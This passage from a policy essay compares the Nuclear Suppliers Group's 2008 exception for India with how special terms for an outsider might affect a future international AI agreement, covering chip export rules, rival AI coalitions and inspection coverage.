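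The Wire expected India to have reservations too, since the commitment not to test went further than the voluntary moratorium India had offered so far. Members had disagreed sharply over Grossi's proposals in November, according to CRSS's *Setback for India As Consensus Eludes NSG Meeting*, and the December draft did not produce a consensus either. Batool still argues in *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access* that the group needs clear rules on admitting countries from outside the treaty.

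The dispute counts against criteria as a practical solution, though conditions for agreeing on them were worse than in 2008. Suppliers had already allowed trade with India, so they had less to offer it in return for new commitments. Relations between China and India had also become more competitive.

### What criteria could have achieved

Published criteria give other outsiders a reason to improve their conduct, which an exception for one named state does not. Turkey joined the NSG as it settled a dispute with the United States over Turkish companies that had supplied the Khan network. Pakistan's letter of May 2016 also suggests that the prospect of joining can change behaviour, although Pakistan sent it one day before applying and was clearly reacting to India. Neither case required a government to limit its nuclear weapons, which would be a much larger concession.

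Criteria would also have made refusal easier to defend. The United States could have told Pakistan which conditions it had failed, instead of saying that Pakistan and India had different histories. Pakistan would have disputed the conditions, but it could not have complained that the rules named its rival. Hibbs adds that case-by-case decisions encourage members to argue on grounds unrelated to export controls and let powerful states apply pressure through their bilateral relationships.

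These advantages depend on demanding conditions. If suppliers had required countries to accept the test ban and stop producing bomb material, India would probably have refused, and the 1992 rule would have stayed in force for everyone. Many critics would have welcomed that, but the three governments that wanted to sell reactors would not have. If suppliers had lowered the conditions to what India would accept, Pakistan could have come close to meeting most of them by signing agreements.

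Israel might have come even closer to meeting the criteria, and its success could have caused the most trouble. At the 2010 review conference, non-aligned governments were already trying to prevent a similar deal for Israel. Lenient criteria would have made such a deal available in advance. Suppliers could have excluded North Korea more easily, for example with Goldschmidt's condition that an applicant must not be in material breach of a safeguards agreement.

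Treaty members had another reason to object. *Another Nail in the Coffin of the NPT* (Arms Control Law, 2014), responding to a proposal to open nuclear trade to states outside the treaty, argued that non-nuclear-weapon states had given up the right to nuclear weapons in return for that trade. The exception gave the same trade to India, which had not given up that right. Published criteria would have offered it to any state that met them, contradicting the 1995 promise for a whole class of states.

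Suppliers could have limited this damage by restricting the offer to countries that were already outside the treaty on a fixed date, so that no member would gain by leaving. Goldschmidt also thought that India should have received less cooperation than non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty, with access to safe power reactors but not to enrichment or reprocessing technology. The NSG kept a version of that second limit, but the American agreement gave India assurances of fuel supply that, according to Goldschmidt, no non-nuclear-weapon state had ever received.

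Published criteria would have harmed Pakistan less than the exception did. For the treaty's members, lenient criteria would have been worse than the exception, and strict criteria would have been better only because they would probably have kept India out.

### Would criteria have stopped the Chinese sales?

Published criteria would probably not have stopped China from selling Chashma-3 and -4 to Pakistan. China relied on the grandfather clause, which doesn't require other members' consent, so it could have done the same whatever criteria the group had set for outsiders. If Pakistan had failed those criteria, China would have had the same reason to avoid asking for the group's consent.

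China also had clear rules. An American diplomatic cable of November 2008, quoted by Balachandran and colleagues, still put the limit at Chashma-2, but China went past it.

If Pakistan had met the criteria, the reactor sales would have gone ahead with the group's approval. The suppliers might have gained an Additional Protocol in Pakistan, better protection for its nuclear material and a record of what China had agreed to. But Pakistan would have had to want that approval, and it could already get the reactors without it.

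The best opportunity to bind China came before the vote on India, when the United States, France and Russia needed its consent and it was asking for equal treatment of outsiders. They could have offered criteria that Pakistan might one day meet and asked China to stop using the grandfather clause in return. China might have refused, or let the exception pass anyway. But after September 2008, China and the other suppliers no longer needed each other's votes.

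That is why the 2011 Carnegie paper had to propose a different incentive, foreign technology. That offer soon lost much of its value too, because China claimed the design of its new export reactor, the Hualong One, as entirely its own.

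## Would special terms for one outsider weaken an AI agreement?

No binding international limit on advanced AI existed in November 2026, so special terms for an outsider would have to be part of an agreement not yet written. The nuclear record suggests that such terms would probably not make members leave, but would make later bargains harder. Most of the differences between AI and nuclear trade would make an exception harder to contain in an AI agreement.

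### What governments and companies have promised

The only AI treaty meant to bind its members is the framework convention on AI of the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and opened for signature in September 2024. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council members. By September 2026 only the European Union had ratified it, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan had signed. Governments that have signed must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but signing doesn't oblige them to carry it out.

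Even in force, the convention would not cap what anyone may build. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that it sets out principles that each state applies through its own law, with some choice about how to treat private companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that it creates no duties aimed at general-purpose AI, models that can do many tasks.

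The United States and China have promised each other less. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes China's State Council confirming both the next day in nearly the same words. Neither government committed to limiting any model, data centre or company.

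Presidents Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Trump said he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

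Another problem with the incident channel is that neither American nor Chinese companies currently supply the information it would carry, as Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents. The Chinese government has wide powers over its companies but divides their supervision among several agencies.

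The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, does not fill this gap. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee all of this. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. It lets the companies choose their own auditors and prescribes no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Lee and Hedlin add that it doesn't require companies to report anything to a regulator. It also places no obligations on other countries.

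Other governments want more global governance of AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of it an "enormous risk" the day before Trump and Xi met (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). Britain plans to use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to broker a global agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). But Washington intends to press the G20 not to create any new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*).

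The most powerful nuclear states had written the nuclear rules, and the 2008 exception went to a weaker country outside them. If the middle powers wrote an AI agreement now, the outsider could well be the United States, which has the strongest AI industry. Special terms for it would be closer to the privileges of the five nuclear-weapon states than to India's exception. If Washington and Beijing wrote the agreement together, the outsider would be a smaller country with enough computing power to matter, and the comparison with India would fit much better.

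### Proposals and clubs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most ambitious of the recent proposals. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the risk of losing control of AI, published it in November 2025. It contains draft treaty language for governments that want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The team describes the draft's thresholds as best guesses that need more study.

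An AI agreement that aims to stop "anyone" from building a superintelligence has little room for an unrestricted outsider. The nuclear treaty could survive India's bombs because it aimed to keep the number of nuclear-armed states small, so one more was only a limited failure. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be a catastrophe for everyone, as the institute fears, an exception that leaves even one capable programme uninspected would defeat the agreement's purpose. A more modest agreement, such as one that asked members to test models and report accidents, could tolerate an outsider much more easily.

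The draft suggests leaving detailed figures out of the main agreement, following the NPT, which left the specifics of inspections to each country and the IAEA. This makes an agreement easier to revise. But the NPT itself set the scope of inspections by requiring full-scope safeguards. If an AI agreement left both the scope and the methods of inspection to separate negotiations, it could end up with different terms for every strong member without anyone voting on an exception.

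Two organisations already offer access to AI technology without the limits. One is Pax Silica, an American-led partnership to secure the supply chains for AI, which has gained 26 signatories since December 2025. On 15 November 2026 ten of them signed a further declaration on protecting sensitive technologies. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* lists the ten as the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Israel and India. The nuclear suppliers' 1992 rule shut out India, Israel and Pakistan, and of those three only Pakistan did not sign the declaration.

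China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. It began with 29 members and soon had 37, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam. Its slogan is "AI for All", and it presents itself as a defence against a Western monopoly, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*.

Pax Silica treats outsiders, above all China, as a source of "coercive dependencies" to reduce, while WAICO presents exclusion as the problem. A country can join both, as Kazakhstan has, because Pax Silica's declaration is not binding. The nuclear suppliers had one club and one rule, so an outsider that did not meet the rule had few alternatives. An AI agreement would begin with two competing groups, each with something to offer a country that disliked the agreement's terms.

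### Have countries asked for equal access to chips?

Advanced AI runs on specialised chips, and governments have already argued about unequal access to them. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners could buy American chips with few restrictions, most countries faced caps, and China and others under American arms embargoes remained barred.

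The rule divided the European Union, putting France and Germany in the favoured group but not Poland. The European Commission objected at once, arguing that the whole Union should be able to buy AI chips without limits. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main limits took effect. It mostly cited the burden on American companies, but it also said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

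This resembles Pakistan's complaint, except that the capped countries got what they wanted within four months. They were allies with money to spend, and Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, also wanted the rule gone. The episode is good evidence that publishing a ranking of countries leads to complaints, but weak evidence that the complaints worked, because the new president disliked his predecessor's policy and might have dropped the rule anyway.

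The United States may have prevented such a quarrel in the Gulf by giving two buyers the same ceiling. In November 2025 its Commerce Department allowed G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, a Saudi company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips. The identical ceilings suggest that neither government would have liked to come second, though both had been negotiating for some time and neither was an outsider to any agreement on limits.

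China has received special terms of another kind. The United States restricts its access to the best chips but has licensed some sales, including Nvidia's H200, according to VOA. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department also issued rules restricting remote access to advanced chips and servers on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that China objected. Both steps were ordinary export policy, and the United States did not ask China for inspections in return. They show that a supplier can loosen and tighten access in the same year, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group found very hard to do after exempting India.

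### The rival who wants the same terms

Pakistan asked for India's terms four times in ten years and got nothing, because it had a record of nuclear sales by Abdul Qadeer Khan, little money and only one powerful friend. Governments would make the same demand in AI, since any of them can compare a neighbour's terms with its own, but the demand would be harder to refuse.

A rival with a clean record and a large market would be harder to turn away, and many countries fit that description for AI. Chip companies would also lobby for it, as reactor builders did for India. A nuclear plant is one huge sale that takes years to arrange, while chipmakers can sell to almost any country with electricity and a data centre.

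Chips are easier to bargain with than the equal status Pakistan mainly wanted, because a supplier can provide them in portions. It could give a rival a third of the computing power the outsider received and raise the amount as the rival accepted more inspection. Whether this would satisfy the rival depends on whether it wants the chips or the recognition. Some governments will want recognition, and Perkovich's point about Pakistan would still apply to them. Any limit on the rival would look unfair if the outsider accepted no limit on its most dangerous work.

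A rival seeking the same terms could be a company as well as a country. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting in September but did not sign the accord. If one developer won special terms under an AI agreement, its competitors would ask their own government for the same, and could use courts, lobbying and campaign donations to press their case. The nuclear record is a poor guide to this kind of rivalry because no private company was in a position to make bombs.

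### The patron who copies the exception

China sold Pakistan reactors by claiming that an old agreement covered them, and the other suppliers could not stop the sales. Suppliers could do the same under an AI agreement that let them judge whether their own sales complied. The remedy is to require evidence for these claims, such as a dated contract submitted when a supplier joins. The nuclear suppliers adopted a requirement like this late and never enforced it.

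Control of the hardware is tighter for AI. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for producing them. To equip a client on a large scale, a patron would need chips from this supply chain or a replacement of its own. China is working on a replacement. It also has leverage over everyone else's supply because, according to The Standard, it is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals.

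But a patron can help a client without shipping chips, by renting it computing power from data centres on the patron's own territory or by giving it a finished model. Washington's rules on remote access are meant to block the first route. Export licensing cannot easily block the second once a developer has published a model for anyone to download. Bessent complained that the foreign models now spreading were "predominantly Chinese".

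A patron could give a client remote access to AI within days, whereas Pakistan's Chinese-supplied Chashma-3 and -4 reactors took more than six years to go from the first public evidence to operation. Other governments had time to object to the reactors, though they wasted it. International inspectors could also account for the reactors' fuel. No inspectorate exists for AI, so a client's new capacity might be harder to monitor as well as quicker to arrive.

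A patron that made its client an offer after an AI exception would probably have mixed motives, as China did in Pakistan. Pax Silica and WAICO are already competing for partners, though there is no AI exception for either to copy. Treating every Chinese or American offer that followed an exception as an effect of it would repeat a mistake some critics of the India deal made.

### Members who feel cheated

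No country left the NPT over the exception for India, though some governments may have resisted extra inspections more firmly as a result. This is only limited reassurance for AI, because an AI agreement would be held together by different things than the NPT is.

Most NPT members did not want nuclear weapons, so they gave up little by staying in, and leaving would have alarmed their neighbours. Most governments do want powerful AI, for its economic benefits and for their armed forces. A member that had held its companies back while an outsider bought chips and kept some of its laboratories closed to inspectors would give up some of the gains from AI every year. It would have a stronger reason to leave than most NPT members had, and its own companies would press it to do so.

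An AI agreement would also depend much more than the NPT does on the voluntary steps that resentment makes less likely. The NPT's central promise has not needed changing since 1968, because what counts as a nuclear weapon has not changed. A limit on computing power for AI could be out of date within a couple of years as developers learned to build more capable systems with less of it. Members would have to keep agreeing to lower thresholds or new kinds of inspection. If even a few refused because they felt cheated, the agreement could gradually stop working without anyone breaking it.

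AI negotiators have one advantage. The India exception went back on the promise of 1995, but potential members of an AI agreement have received no such promise. Negotiators could say at the start that some outsiders may get access on stated conditions, so members would know this before joining. The drawback is that potential members would also know that joining was not the only way to get access.

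Many of the countries most likely to resent special terms for one outsider have not yet joined any binding AI agreement. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports that, as of July 2025, no country from the Global Majority (roughly Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East) had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, although five Latin American countries had helped draft it. Unequal terms would give these countries a reason not to join an AI agreement in the first place, rather than a reason to leave one.

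### An invented example

As a made-up example, suppose the world has 100 units of computing power suitable for advanced AI. Members of an agreement hold 80, all under inspection, so the agreement covers 80 per cent. One outsider holds 12, and other countries outside the agreement hold the remaining 8.

The members offer the outsider access to their chip market if it puts 8 of its 12 units under inspection. It agrees, and coverage rises to 88 of 100 units. A rival patron then gives a client 3 new units outside the agreement, so inspectors now cover 88 of 103, or about 85 per cent.

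The deal would reduce coverage only if members holding more than 5.6 units, or 7 per cent of the members' computing power, left the agreement. Coverage started at 80 per cent, and 80 per cent of 103 is 82.4. If nobody left, the patron would have to give its clients more than 10 new units for coverage to fall.

| Situation | Units inspected | Total units | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 80 | 100 | 80% |
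| Outsider opens 8 units | 88 | 100 | 88% |
| Patron equips a client with 3 | 88 | 103 | About 85% |
| Members holding 5.6 units also leave | 82.4 | 103 | 80% |

If the patron would have equipped the client anyway, the case for the deal is stronger. Coverage would have fallen to 80 of 103, or about 78 per cent, without the deal, so the deal adds nearly 8 percentage points. The deal's opponents therefore have to show that it caused the patron to act.

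The calculation so far favours the deal, but it treats each member as either in or out, and the nuclear record suggests that the damage comes from members who stay. Suppose every member stays but becomes a little less helpful, so that inspectors can verify only 93 per cent of what they could before in member states. They now cover 74.4 units there and 8 in the outsider's territory, which makes 82.4 again, so the whole gain is gone. An agreement would need a good way to measure cooperation to detect this, because the number of members would not change.

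The sum also treats all units as alike. The outsider had 12 uninspected units and now has 4, so the deal prevents a dangerous training run that needs 5 units but not one that needs 3. The outsider might even do more dangerous work than before. If it had used only 3 of its 12 units for frontier research and the rest for ordinary business, it could move the business work to the inspected units and use all 4 uninspected ones for frontier research. Kimball similarly warned that foreign fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs, though India has apparently made little use of that opportunity.

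Growth also changes the result. Suppose everyone's computing power doubles and the outsider still opens only the 8 units it promised. Inspectors then cover 168 of 206 units, under 82 per cent, and most of the benefit is gone. If the outsider had instead promised two-thirds of its units, inspectors would cover 176 and stay at about 85 per cent. A fixed list, like the one in India's safeguards agreement, is therefore a much worse model for AI than a promise to open a fixed share of units.

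Even an accurate count of chips would give inspectors less assurance than a count of plutonium. When plutonium leaves an inspected store, the inventory shows a shortfall, but a company can train a model on inspected chips and copy it to uninspected ones without moving the inspected chips. Inspectors would have to know what the chips were computing, which is harder to check and exposes commercial and military secrets. Partial inspection worked tolerably at Chashma because the plants there were separate from Pakistan's weapons programme, but it would give weaker assurance for AI chips.

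### Whether to accommodate the outsider

The main argument for special terms is that the alternative may be no inspection at all. India built its arsenal despite thirty-four years of restrictions. An AI outsider with its own chips and researchers would move faster, and members would know less about its work with each year that passed without contact. A deal would at least let inspectors into some of its laboratories and set up a procedure for reporting accidents, which even the United States and China have hardly begun to arrange between themselves.

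Supporters could also argue that the India deal did less harm than its critics predicted, and that China had its own reasons for selling reactors to Pakistan, the worst outcome. Governments that refused special terms to an AI outsider for fear of setting a precedent would certainly lose its participation, to avoid a harm that might not happen. If the outsider were the United States or China, an agreement without it might not control much, however fair its terms.

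Opponents have an equally serious objection to what the members would be selling. Suppliers could sell India reactors and fuel while withholding enrichment and reprocessing technology, although that separation was imperfect. With AI, the useful product and the dangerous one are often the same chip. The members would be supplying the outsider with the capability that the agreement was meant to control, and a promise about how it used 8 of its 12 units might not justify that.

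Opponents of special terms could add that members lose most of their leverage over an outsider once they admit it. The nuclear suppliers had little leverage over India after they exempted it, and they had obtained no limit on its weapons. An AI outsider in a negotiating position like India's would expect equally generous terms, and every later applicant would start negotiating from those terms.

This objection is stronger for an AI agreement than it was for India's exception because an AI agreement would have few members at first. When the suppliers made the exception for India, almost every country had already joined the NPT, and the treaty was permanent. If the members of a new AI agreement offered good terms to an outsider in the first years, governments still deciding whether to join might prefer the outsider's position. Publishing criteria for such terms would not remove the temptation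 to stay out, and lenient criteria would extend it to every government.

Members could narrow the disagreement by renting computing power to the outsider instead of shipping it chips. A member loses control of chips once it ships them, although they age quickly and the buyer will want newer ones. If members rented out computing power from data centres on their own territory, as some companies already do for foreign customers, they could stop the service if the outsider turned inspectors away. The India exception had no automatic penalty for a nuclear test, but here each member could enforce the bargain at once. A powerful outsider would probably resist being that dependent, and the United States and China, which have their own data centres, would have no need to accept it.
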